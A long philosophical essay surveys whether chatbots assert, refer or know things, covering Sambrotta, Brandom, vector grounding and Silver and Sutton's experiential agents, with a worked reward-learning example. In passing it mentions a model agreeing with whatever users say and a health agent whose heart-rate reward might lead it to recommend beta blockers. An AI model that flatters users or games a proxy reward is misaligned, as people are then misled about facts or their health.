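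Sambrotta accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but regards these as surface features. On Sambrotta's own account of rules, it is hard to see what deeper features there could be. The 2023 paper takes its title from Wittgenstein's remark that God, looking into our minds, could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Sambrotta concludes that following a rule does not depend on inner representations, and that a computer would have to follow rules independently of its internal mechanisms. In that case, the statistics inside a model can't disqualify it from following rules, any more than the nerve cells in Ana's head disqualify her.

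*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines a more general version of this argument, in which critics explain away a model's apparent beliefs by describing how its behaviour came about. The paper finds such explanations a serious but not decisive challenge.

Gubelmann also sees language as a social practice with norms of correct use, but uses the idea to defend models against Harnad. If meaning does not consist in a link between words and things, a model can't be missing that link. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that models do lack it, using a story about a clever octopus. The octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. When a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with sticks, Bender and Koller say the octopus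 fails to help because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

Gubelmann replies that the octopus only needed to overhear more conversation. It could have given good advice if it had also listened to two other islanders who constantly talked about fending off bears. Most people know what sticks are but still couldn't help someone fend off a bear.

Floridi and colleagues take Gubelmann to mean that human feedback gives models meaning by bringing them into norm-governed practices. They answer that people use models within these practices, but the models do not take part. This reply doesn't weaken Gubelmann's case against the grounding problem, because that case removes one reason for denying that models understand without claiming that they do. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model might refer successfully and still produce false or unstable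 statements, so solving the problem of reference would leave questions about commitment and accountability. The islander advised by the octopus faces a problem of accountability, because the islander would hold a friend responsible for advice that the friend never gave.

### Sanctions and responsibility

The argument about responsibility in Sambrotta's 2023 paper is better than the one about statistics. The Committee on Publication Ethics and the journal *Nature* had opposed listing ChatGPT as an author of scientific papers because it cannot take responsibility for its output, even if it can make real contributions. Sambrotta thinks that making such contributions requires the ability to take responsibility, because anyone who uses language with understanding must be able to take responsibility for what they say. On this view, an entity that cannot do so is more like a spell-checker than an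 author.

According to Sambrotta (2026), holding someone responsible involves being able to teach them through sanctions. People blame a roommate who eats their leftovers, and jail tax evaders, partly to change how they behave in future. A machine that cannot suffer or enjoy anything cannot be taught this way, because it cannot appreciate a punishment as a punishment. Butlin and Viebahn, whose account of machine assertion Sambrotta discusses, also require that a speaker be open to sanctions, and they add that its output must have the function of describing something. Further training for accuracy could plausibly give a model's output that function, so the sanctions requirement is harder to meet.

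How hard this requirement is to meet depends on what counts as a sanction. Ben's sanction would have been to trust Ana less the next morning, which need not have hurt her. Someone who didn't care what other people thought could still know that Paris is the capital of France, so requiring the speaker to suffer seems too strong. Scorekeeping does require that a successful challenge change what the speaker goes on to say and do. Researchers can test for that. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) did so on a small scale with one model, which talked about revising its position but did not clearly acknowledge its withdrawals.

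Brandom separates sentience, the conscious awareness of a living creature, from sapience, the ability to grasp concepts and reason with them. A thermostat responds reliably to its surroundings but has neither. Sambrotta cites Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) as a recent challenge to many philosophers' assumption that sapience requires sentience. If Simonelli is right, a machine's inability to suffer does not by itself prevent it from understanding what it says.

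Sambrotta replies that models lack more than sentience, because they cannot hold normative statuses at all. But in 2023 Sambrotta explained this mainly by their inability to suffer or enjoy anything. Without that explanation, the reply depends on the statistical nature of training, which should not matter if rule-following is independent of internal mechanisms.

### What a chatbot does when it seems to assert something

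If a chatbot that says Paris is the capital of France isn't asserting it, it must be doing something that looks very similar. One suggestion is that it speaks by proxy, as a spokesperson does. This works fairly well for an airline's chatbot that describes the refund policy, since customers can take the airline to be the speaker. But it works badly for a general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about platypuses, because the developer has not considered the answer and the user is the one asking. Sambrotta rejects the proxy account because no identifiable person or organisation stands behind the content in a typical conversation.

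Fintan Mallory proposes that chatbot users play a game of make-believe in which they treat the output as if somebody had said it. Mallory draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who pointed out that people can use make-believe to learn about real things. Someone who says that a town lies on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but gives the town's true location. Make-believe can therefore explain how people learn from a chatbot even if it asserts nothing. The explanation fits less well with users who aren't pretending and simply believe the output.

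Williams and Bayne think that assertion comes in degrees. They compare chatbots to small children, whose early utterances are more than noise but not yet full assertions, and call what both produce "proto-assertion". Sambrotta objects that a child partly understands what follows from what, whereas a model responds to an entirely different kind of norm, one concerning which tokens tend to occur together.

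The two kinds of norm overlap. In a correct proof, the most likely next line is usually one that follows from the lines before it, so a model that predicts proofs well has to be sensitive to what follows from what. The norms conflict where most people reason badly, because the likely continuation is then a fallacy. A model that pointed out a common fallacy instead of repeating it would be some evidence for Williams and Bayne's view.

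Sambrotta calls chatbot output "degenerate speech acts". A bystander at a wedding who declares the couple married says the correct words but doesn't marry them, because the bystander lacks the authority. On Sambrotta's view, a chatbot's answer similarly has the form of an assertion, but there is no agent to take on the commitment.

Other accounts let models take part in the practice without full responsibility. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes responding to norms from owning them, and allows that models can really take part by responding to them. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale has his own version of this view, which Belshaw quotes in the title of a blog post, *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explicitly divides the labour, with models generating candidate moves and people determining their standing.

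This last account describes everyday use of chatbots well. If Ben repeats Ana's forecast, he can send anyone who doubts it to Ana. If he repeats a chatbot's forecast, there may be nobody to send them to, so he should be ready to defend it himself, but he may not realize this. According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), when a text sounds more certain than its support allows, readers treat its claims as established and reason from them, and the source never has to answer for the result. People write such texts too, but readers can usually find the writer and complain.

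### Whether a community could give models the status

Commitments and entitlements may come from the way people treat one another, just as Paris is the capital of France because people treat it as the capital. If so, it is not obvious why people couldn't extend them to models. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's own theory to argue that any AI system that can offer reasons and ask other people for theirs can belong to the space of reasons, however complex its neural network. Grzankowski and colleagues think that the way people ordinarily credit models with knowledge and beliefs is some evidence that models have them, though further evidence can override it. They urge much more caution about crediting models with consciousness.

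Treating something as a speaker is not enough. Villagers might ask a well questions and take the echoes for answers, but if they challenged an answer, the well would only echo the challenge. A chatbot can respond to a challenge much better than that.

*Asymmetric Communication* sets a stricter standard by requiring scorekeeping to be reciprocal. Ana can also hold Ben to what he said about the barometer. A model that agrees with whatever the user says does not hold the user to earlier claims, but one that objects when the user contradicts them is at least doing what a scorekeeper would do.

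It is also unclear who the speaker would be. After withdrawing her forecast at dawn, Ana can't predict a storm at noon without explaining herself. A popular model takes part in many conversations at once, and a withdrawal in one does not affect the others unless developers build something that connects them. People who wanted to hold models to their claims would have to decide whether the speaker was the model, the product built on it, or each conversation separately. These difficulties don't rule out holding models to their claims, but doing so would take more than a change of attitude.

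Even if the project succeeded, it would only make models into speakers, without giving their claims any more support. The evidence for a storm comes from the sky and the barometer, however people treat the forecaster. Someone could argue that an answer is correct whenever human raters agree on it, so feedback training supplies the truth along with the norms. On that view, a model whose raters all believed that the continents never move would be right to agree with them, and it would depend on people for its standard in every subject.

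The critics disagree about whether models could ever acquire the status. Floridi and colleagues come closest to ruling it out. They hold that commitments presuppose conscious agency and mental states, and that rewarding or punishing a language model would be meaningless. Any machine without consciousness would fail this test, however it behaved. Sambrotta claims only that current systems lack the status. The 2023 paper allows that highly complex interactive systems could one day be agents with rights and responsibilities, and the 2026 commentary says that future developments may narrow the gap. Muhammad's conclusion also covers only current models.

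If a future machine kept its commitments from one conversation to the next, withdrew claims when it lost an argument, and held its users to what they had said, Sambrotta would have to reassess it. Floridi and colleagues could dismiss it only by arguing that it was not conscious. They assert that commitment requires consciousness but do not explain why an unconscious machine that did all this would still fall short of commitment.

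### Whether knowledge needs the status at all

Reliabilists count the chicken-sexers as knowing which chicks are male, so they can reject the argument's first premise. Sellars disagreed, because he thought a person's report of what they see counts as knowledge only if they also know that such reports are reliable. This would exclude chicken-sexers who had no idea how good they were.

Brandom is more accommodating. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he allows that someone can be entitled to a claim without being able to give reasons for it, so long as the person assessing the claim has grounds to think the claimant reliable. A farmer who has checked a chicken-sexer's record can therefore say that the chicken-sexer knows a chick's sex, and the farmer supplies the reasons.

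The same seems to hold for models. A user who has checked a model's answers about capital cities against an atlas has grounds for thinking it reliable about them, and could count it as entitled to its answer about France. Brandom would probably object that the model has not claimed anything, so it has no commitment to be entitled to. He thinks that chicken-sexers can be exceptions only because they give and ask for reasons in the rest of their lives, and that a creature that never did so would have no beliefs, however reliable its responses. The disagreement is then about whether a model has beliefs or makes claims, rather than whether its answers are well supported.

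People can learn from a model's answers whichever side is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words mean nothing because it lacks the necessary intentions, yet they accept that readers can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from its outputs. A reader who has good grounds to trust a model about capitals, and learns from it that Paris is the capital of France, has a belief that both Brandom and a reliabilist could count as knowledge. Accountability doesn't explain where the model's reliability comes from. A model could be reliable only because its sources were, or because training had given it some connection of its own to what they described.

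## The view that training on text at scale already connects models to the world

People who write that the train from Paris to Lyon takes about two hours have usually taken it or looked it up. They would give a different time if the cities were further apart. Text therefore carries information about railways as well as about how people write, and a model that learned to predict enough of it might pick up both. On this view, human authors connect a model to the world much as reporters connect newspaper readers to events abroad.

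The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend a version of this view in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, circulated in 2023 and published in 2026. A model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and calculates new vectors from old ones. This raises a new version of Harnad's problem, which is how a vector can be about Paris, whether or not a person interprets it that way, if the model only relates it to other vectors. The problem doesn't arise for a photocopier, because whoever wrote the original page meant something by it, but models produce sentences that nobody has written before.

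Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think Harnad's sensory images would solve the problem. Connecting the word "dog" to a mental image of a dog only connects one representation to another, and something still has to make the image about dogs.

### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an internal state is about Paris only if it carries information about Paris and was preserved by evolution, learning or training because it carries that information.

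Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and causal chains can be much longer. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have read or heard accounts that trace back to people who handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain. They add that even word order carries some information, since people tend to mention events in the order in which they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered".

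Representation requires the possibility of error as well as information. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age but cannot misrepresent it. Selection makes error possible. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function, and a heart that stops has failed. Similarly, evolution preserved certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

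Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback can select a model's internal states in the same way. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in one answer and Canberra in another, and a rater checks and prefers Canberra. Training then strengthens whatever inside the model led to "Canberra". Over many thousands of comparisons, training favors states that carry information about the facts, because they help to produce true answers. Carrying this information becomes their function. A model that hallucinates can therefore still refer to things. If the finished model sometimes says Sydney, it is talking about Australia but misrepresenting it.

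The argument works only if the raters checked the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this limit and apply the argument only to subjects where the feedback emphasised accuracy.

The theory also has the strange consequence that two identical networks can differ in whether their answers refer to anything. Suppose engineers give an untrained network random weights that happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. The network would answer every question as the trained model does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its answers would refer to nothing, because nothing had selected its internal states. They would say the same of a perfect copy of a person that lightning accidentally created in a swamp. On this theory, we can't settle whether a model refers to anything by testing what it can do, because the answer depends on how it acquired those abilities.

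### What larger scale adds

Pretraining fits the theory less easily because it rewards a model only for predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can still select for internal states that are about the world. A model can predict text by memorising passages or by representing whatever produced them, and memorising takes a lot of capacity when people describe the same facts in many different ways.

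Suppose the training text describes the distances between 1,000 cities, which form 499,500 pairs. People may describe each distance in kilometres, in hours by train or as "just down the road". A model that stored two coordinates for each city would need only 2,000 numbers to work out all the distances, including some that nobody had written down. Memorising more text about the same cities would take more storage, but the number of coordinates would stay the same. The effect of adding more weights to the model is less clear, because they also leave more room for memorising.

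The connection between prediction and economy is exact. A compression program can store a token to which the model gives probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, so a whole text takes about

Σᵢ log₂ [1 / P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)]

bits. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of one half, storing the word takes one bit. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 1 in 1,024, storing it takes ten. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make this same sum as small as possible, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. The best way to compress text about a structured subject is often to represent the structure.

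Training does not guarantee that a model will learn the structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the claim only for limited domains, and their best example is a model that learned to track the positions of pieces in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Ordinary writing is much messier than a list of moves, and some facts, such as birthdays, have no structure to learn.

Text depends on the people who wrote it as well as on the world. When those people are right, predicting what they write is much the same as representing the world accurately, but pretraining also rewards a model for reproducing their shared mistakes. Larger scale therefore strengthens the case that models represent the world, but it doesn't remove the writers' influence.

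### Why cameras and bodies are not the test

If accuracy training on text can meet both conditions, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that adding a camera or a body would not be enough. Their example is SayCan, a robot system in which a language model breaks a spoken request into simple steps and a separate program moves the robot. If the robot drops a cup, nothing changes inside the language model, so the body doesn't help the model's words refer to things. They think training a model on whether a robot's actions succeed could help.

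Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine recording everything that people see, hear and feel, and every movement they make, and training a model to predict the recordings. This model would have far more information about the world than a text model, and would probably talk more sensibly. But it would still be learning from people's encounters with the world rather than its own. They conclude that text, pictures and these imaginary recordings differ in how much information they carry, but that none of them provides direct contact with the world.

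They are less convincing about CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They consider its internal states unlikely to refer to things in the world, because training gave those states no function that involves the world. But they allow that training a model to predict the moves of a board game can provide such a function, and training one to match a photograph to the words "a dog on a sofa" seems at least as likely to reward a state that tracks dogs.

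### Reference inherited from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) reach a similar conclusion without requiring selection. In their example, as adapted by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a student called Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had not heard of Giuseppe Peano, an Italian mathematician, before, and the proof was really Kurt Gödel's. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, it is false, but it is still about Peano, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model gets its names the same way, because its training text consists of words that people have already used to refer to things.

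Saul Kripke, the philosopher who developed this account of names, added that a new user must intend to use the name for the same person. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the necessary intention is little more than an intention to belong to the community, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) agrees that on such a theory the absence of perception cannot settle whether models refer, but denies that a chain of word use alone fully explains reference.

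Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) ask how much of the meaning of a model's output could be inherited from human text if the model worked like a copying machine. They think even new sentences could inherit their meaning this way. New names are harder to explain. Suppose a model sorts a shop's sales records, finds a group of customers nobody had noticed, and starts calling them "the Tuesday regulars". No earlier speaker used that name for those customers, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that one could explain such cases by crediting the model with beliefs, desires and intentions, which would make it more than a copying machine.

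Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) hold that a concept's meaning comes at least partly from its role in thinking, so they look for meaning in the relations between a model's own concepts. The word "and" is the simplest case. Anyone who accepts A and accepts B may conclude "A and B", and anyone who accepts "A and B" may conclude each one separately. If a model reliably follows these rules, it seems to mean by "and" what people mean.

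Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, switching on a lamp only when both of its inputs are on, without meaning anything. The rules for "and" give it a meaning only if A and B are claims. This doesn't refute Piantadosi and Hill if the rest of a model's words have meaning, but it shows that "and" can't give the other words their meaning. The role of a name is also less informative than the role of "and". A perfect duplicate of Paris on a distant planet would fit everything the model learned about Paris, and only the origin of the training text would make the model's word refer to the one in France.

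### Thought without senses, and the case for full AI cognition

David Chalmers argued in 2023 that thought does not require the senses, and that there could be "pure thinkers" that think but have never sensed anything. This is easiest to imagine in mathematics, since a being without senses might still work out that there is no largest prime number. If such beings are possible, a model's lack of eyes and ears doesn't prove that it has no thoughts. The model would still need information from somewhere to learn that Paris exists, and its training text might provide that information.

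Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further and argue that ChatGPT has a mind much like a person's. They start with everyday observations, such as ChatGPT understanding a question about the capital of France and answering it. Answering is normally a sign of knowing, knowing involves believing, and actions are normally signs of goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions, unless there is strong evidence to the contrary.

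Cappelen and Dever treat it as a fact that ChatGPT can talk about Paris, and leave it to theorists to explain how. Most philosophers work in the opposite order, first asking what reference requires and then checking whether a model has it. Cappelen and Dever point out that people knew they could talk about Paris long before anyone had a theory of how words refer, and that every such theory is still disputed. They also think that billions of conversations with chatbots count for far more than a few philosophers' reactions to a thought experiment about an octopus on a telegraph cable.

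The argument relies on people being excellent at detecting minds. Cappelen and Dever ask how often anyone has mistaken a mindless thing for something with a mind. But people's good record comes from a world where almost nothing without a mind could hold a conversation. Developers train models to write what a person would write, so a model would seem to understand whether or not it did. Even ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements into questions, persuaded some people that it understood them. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the impression of understanding doesn't have to be conclusive evidence, but this is a specific reason to trust it less.

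### Missing intentions and borrowed connections

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words mean something only if the speaker has suitable intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to mean a baseball bat. Most people would still judge her statement false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat she meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages.

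They think models lack the intentions. A model gives "bat" the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the author meant, and training teaches it only to predict tokens. If it intends anything, they say, it intends to predict the next token.

The point about codes applies only to the model's input. The model then combines the vector for "bat" with those of the surrounding words, so "bat" in a sentence about caves soon has a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about baseball. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also require only that an intention be an internal representation that explains what the speaker says, even if the speaker can't describe it. A model with an internal state that represented the flying animal and caused it to write "bat" would seem to have such an intention. Whether models have such states is partly an empirical question.

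Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that writes exactly what English speakers write but means something completely different. Because a model trained on this community's text would end up with the same weights, Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But changing what words mean usually changes what people write. If English speakers used "Paris" for Rome, they would write that Paris is the capital of Italy. Keeping the text the same would require changing the meanings of many words together, or changing the world. Even then, Mandelkern and Linzen could say that the two models referred to different things, because their words had different histories.

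In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects to the selection argument. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so its survival depends on whether its eyes detect flies, whereas a model's training depends on whether raters approve of its text. The raters are in contact with the world, and Cojocariu concludes that the model's contact is only derived from theirs.

A sniffer dog has no use for drugs, and a handler decides when it has earned a reward, but its bark still indicates drugs. So the reward can depend on someone else's judgement without making the signal about that judgement. Unlike a text-trained model, though, the dog can smell the drugs. Cojocariu's better point is therefore that nothing in the world affects the model's states directly, in the way that a passing fly affects the frog's.

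Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars. The settlers quickly stop thinking of "outside" as a place for fresh air, because going there without a suit would kill them. The model may go on recommending a walk outside until somebody writes about the new conditions. A settler could describe them in a prompt, but the model couldn't discover them on its own. The example shows that the model depends on people for its evidence. It doesn't show that the model's words refer to nothing, since a person with outdated information can still be talking about the real world.

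The distinction between reference and evidence also helps with the charge that a model's link to the world is second-hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that much human thought, such as thought about uranium, is second-hand too. In a 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they concede that models differ substantially from animals and people in depending completely on such links. This dependence may not matter for reference, because a name can pass through any number of speakers and still refer to the same thing. It matters more for evidence, because a person can sometimes go and look.

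### Reference without warrant

Lucy refers to Peano, but she has poor support for what she says about him. The same features of the theory that make it easy for a model to refer also let Lucy refer without a true belief or a reliable source. Poibeau points out that chatbots can make the same kind of mistake. If a chatbot says that Lyon is the capital of France, its answer is wrong only if it refers to Lyon and France. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that reference is not enough for knowledge, and they do not claim that models know anything.

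Cappelen and Dever do claim it, so they need to say what evidence a model has. They reject the simple answer that its evidence is the testimony in its training text, because a model at the start of training doesn't understand English, and a finished one rejects some of what it read. They suggest that a model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way gives it evidence. They compare this to the way a sentence can strike an English speaker as ungrammatical before the speaker can say why. A model asked for the capital of Mongolia might similarly "see" that it is Ulaanbaatar.

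But a speaker's feel for grammar is good evidence because English grammar depends on how English speakers talk, and the speaker learned from them. The movement of continents doesn't depend on how people talk. A model trained on the geology of 1900 would have a strong tendency to write that the continents had never moved. That tendency would be excellent evidence of what geologists wrote, but it would be evidence about the continents only to the extent that the geologists were right.

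Selecting a model for accuracy does not close this gap by itself. Selection can give the model's states the function of carrying information about the world, but they may perform that function badly, as a diseased heart may pump blood badly. A reliabilist would want to know how often the model's answers are true, and whether they would still be true on questions where its training text is wrong or missing.

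## The view that models must learn from their own experience

A model could have been trained on everything geologists had written by 1900 without learning that the continents move. Geologists learned this by taking measurements at sea. Some AI researchers accept that human text has this limit, but think a different design would remove it. They want to build systems that act and learn from the results.

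*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known statement of this view. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that takes actions) learns by trial and error to get more of some reward. Silver and Sutton imagine agents that learned to reason from people of earlier times. An agent from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that can't do this will only echo what people already believe.

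They propose an agent with a single stream of experience lasting months or years, long enough to find out whether its advice worked. A chatbot, by contrast, usually answers a question and carries little over to the next conversation. The agent would also do more than exchange text with a user, and might run programs, read sensors or point a telescope.

The most important change for grounding is in the reward. People who rank a model's answers usually judge them before anyone has acted on them, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it has prejudged the cake. Someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty provides what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, because the report is based on the recipe's result. Both rewards come from people, but only a grounded reward can favor a recipe that experts would have rejected.

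Silver and Sutton also expect agents to stop reasoning only in human language, since more efficient ways of thinking probably exist. They admit this could make agents harder to interpret. Such an agent might have excellent evidence of a storm but be unable to tell anyone what the evidence was, which would satisfy a reliabilist but not Sellars.

### A health agent that learns from heart rate

One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a health agent that receives its reward from measurements such as resting heart rate and hours of sleep. Suppose a user called Rosa asks such an agent to make her fitter, and its reward r for each week is

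r = fall in resting heart rate (beats per minute) + 2 × gain in nightly sleep (hours)

The agent keeps a prediction Q of the reward for each plan it could suggest. After trying a plan, it moves the prediction part of the way towards the reward it received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, say 0.2, that controls how much one week counts.

At first the agent predicts a reward of 1 for evening runs and 0.8 for morning walks, perhaps because of what it has read, so it suggests runs. Rosa's wristband shows that her heart rate falls by one beat per minute, but she sleeps 45 minutes less each night. The reward is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the prediction for runs drops to 1 + 0.2 × (−1.5) = 0.7. Walks now have the higher prediction, and the agent suggests them for the second week. Her heart rate falls by another half beat, she sleeps 15 minutes longer than before she started, and the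 reward is 1. The prediction for walks rises to 0.84.

One week is weak evidence, because Rosa may have slept badly for some other reason. But the agent can switch between the plans and compare many weeks of each. Reading about people who run in the evening is less informative, because those people may differ from Rosa in ways that also affect their sleep.

Fitness takes months to build, so an agent that looked only at this week's reward would miss most of the benefit. Sutton's answer, known as temporal difference learning, is to predict the total future reward V(s) from the current situation s, and to correct that prediction using the next situation s′:

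V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton gave the example of a chess player who takes a piece. The player's expectation of winning goes up, and this rise rewards the move long before the game ends. In the same way, a drop in Rosa's heart rate in January could raise the agent's prediction for June. Until June, though, the agent is learning partly from its own forecast.

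### What the loop removes and what it leaves

Nobody has written that evening runs shorten Rosa's sleep by 45 minutes. If a wristband's reading counts as an observation, the agent's evidence for this claim does not come from anyone's testimony. Dependence of origin remains, because the agent got the idea of evening runs and the words for them from people.

Dependence of standard is only partial here. People decided that heart rate and sleep matter, and that an extra hour of sleep is worth a drop of two beats per minute, but a measurement showed whether Rosa's heart rate fell. By contrast, when raters simply choose the answer they like, their preference both sets the aim and determines whether an answer meets it.

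Sutton places little weight on who sets an agent's goal. He told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary": for a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it may be getting nuts. On his account, knowledge consists of claims about what will follow what in the agent's stream of experience, and the agent can test these claims whatever its goal. So the choice of reward influences what an agent tries to learn, but doesn't determine whether its claims are true.

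I think this is mostly right, but it covers less than it seems to.

People reward a falling heart rate because they believe it indicates fitness, and nothing in the loop tests that belief. Beta blockers, a common heart medicine, also lower the heart rate, so an agent with this reward might learn to recommend them. Its evidence would support the claim that Rosa's heart rate fell, but whether she is fitter would still have to be judged from other people's medical research.

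Silver and Sutton suggest letting users correct the reward. A neural network would combine the measurements into a score, and the network would gradually adjust to the user's satisfaction. Rosa could then complain about the pills. But this makes her judgement the final standard of success, and she is a much better judge of how she feels than of the state of her arteries.

Another possibility is to reward learning itself. Sutton told the Chinese journalist 金 (2026), in *对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that a baby plays with a toy until it has nothing more to learn from it, then gets bored and moves on. He would like agents to measure their own learning progress and treat it as a reward. People would still write that rule, but they wouldn't choose what the agent found out. People don't choose their own basic rewards either, since evolution determined what hurts and what tastes good, but we still consider what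 a child learns by touching a stove to be the child's own knowledge.

### Sutton's and LeCun's cases against predicting text

Sutton criticizes language models more harshly on his own than in his work with Silver. He told Patel that people have a model of the world and that language models mimic people without having one. He said they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that a model can predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that it would produce a prediction but would not be surprised by a different reply, meaning that the reply would not change the model.

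The contrast between what people say and what happens is overstated. A report of an experiment usually describes the set-up before the result, so a model has to predict the result to predict the rest of the report well. Pretraining also changes a model's weights when a prediction fails. Sutton's complaint applies better to a finished model, whose weights normally stay fixed. If Rosa tells a chatbot that she slept badly, it can use this for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change.

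His colleague Khurram Javed makes a more careful version of the point in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Javed doesn't object to pretraining, and he accepts that new text in a conversation changes a model's state. He also says the coding tool Cursor updates some of its models' weights from users' behaviour, though he would rather teach his own copy than compete with 100,000 other users. The gap therefore comes from how developers usually run language models, and they could close at least part of it.

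Sutton and Javed want continual learning because of what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no training, however long, can prepare the agent for everything it will meet. Javed argues that artificial training data don't solve this problem because people have to decide which data are good. To train a drone on such data to navigate by echoes, as bats do, developers would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to simulate it, but they wouldn't need those experts if the drone learned by flying.

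Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta for about 12 years and became its chief AI scientist, also wants systems that predict the world instead of text. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. His preferred design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Given an early part x of a video and a later part y, one network f turns each part into a vector, and another network g tries to predict the second vector from the first. Training reduces the error

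‖g(f(x)) − f(y)‖²

If a cup is sliding towards the edge of a table, the model should predict that the cup will fall, but the vectors can leave out details such as reflections on the glass. If f gave the same vector for every video, however, the error could be zero and the model would have learned nothing, so developers have to add a safeguard against this. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported predicting such vectors but found current models brittle.

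In this kind of training the correct answer comes from the video, so no author's mistaken belief about cups can affect it. But a model that learns only from videos depends on what people chose to film, and it can't push the cup to see what happens, whereas Sutton's agent could. In a July 2026 talk in Shanghai, described by the journalist 胡 in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026), Sutton also complained that many researchers treat world models as low-level physics simulators. He thinks a world model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

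### Starting from human text

A language model that started with random weights could hardly begin to learn by trial and error. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible messages of ten tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. An agent that picked tokens at random would almost never give a user any advice, so it would almost never receive a useful reward.

An early experiment showed that pretraining on text helps a model learn from its own experience. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments* (Carta et al., 2023) placed a small language model in a simple game that described its surroundings in words. The model had to follow instructions, such as going to a red ball, by choosing among a few actions like turning left or moving forward. Reinforcement learning updated its weights according to whether it succeeded. The pretrained model improved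 quickly, while versions of the network without pretraining struggled. The model got its evidence about the effects of its actions from the game, but people had written the game, its descriptions and its rewards.

Developers have since applied the same idea to much more useful tasks. Silver and Sutton describe coding agents that learn by running their programs and seeing the results, and prototypes that operate a computer through the same screen a person uses. Their main example, the mathematics system AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more.

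Patel suggested to Sutton that language models are therefore a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it always has been, perhaps because researchers get attached to it. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, became stronger by learning without human games. But a program can play millions of games of Go against itself, and the rules determine who won. Rosa can supply only a week of evidence each week. Silver and Sutton themselves say that game-playing methods never carried over to open-ended problems, and that learning in the physical world can go no faster than events there unfold.

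This dispute is about how to build capable systems, and the argument about grounding doesn't depend on its outcome. If starting from text leaves only dependence of origin, the health agent is in the same position as the astronomer who learned optics from teachers and then found a comet. The risk is that inherited beliefs also determine what the agent tries. An agent that had read that walking was useless might never suggest a walk, and so never learn otherwise. Occasionally trying plans that look worse would reduce this risk.

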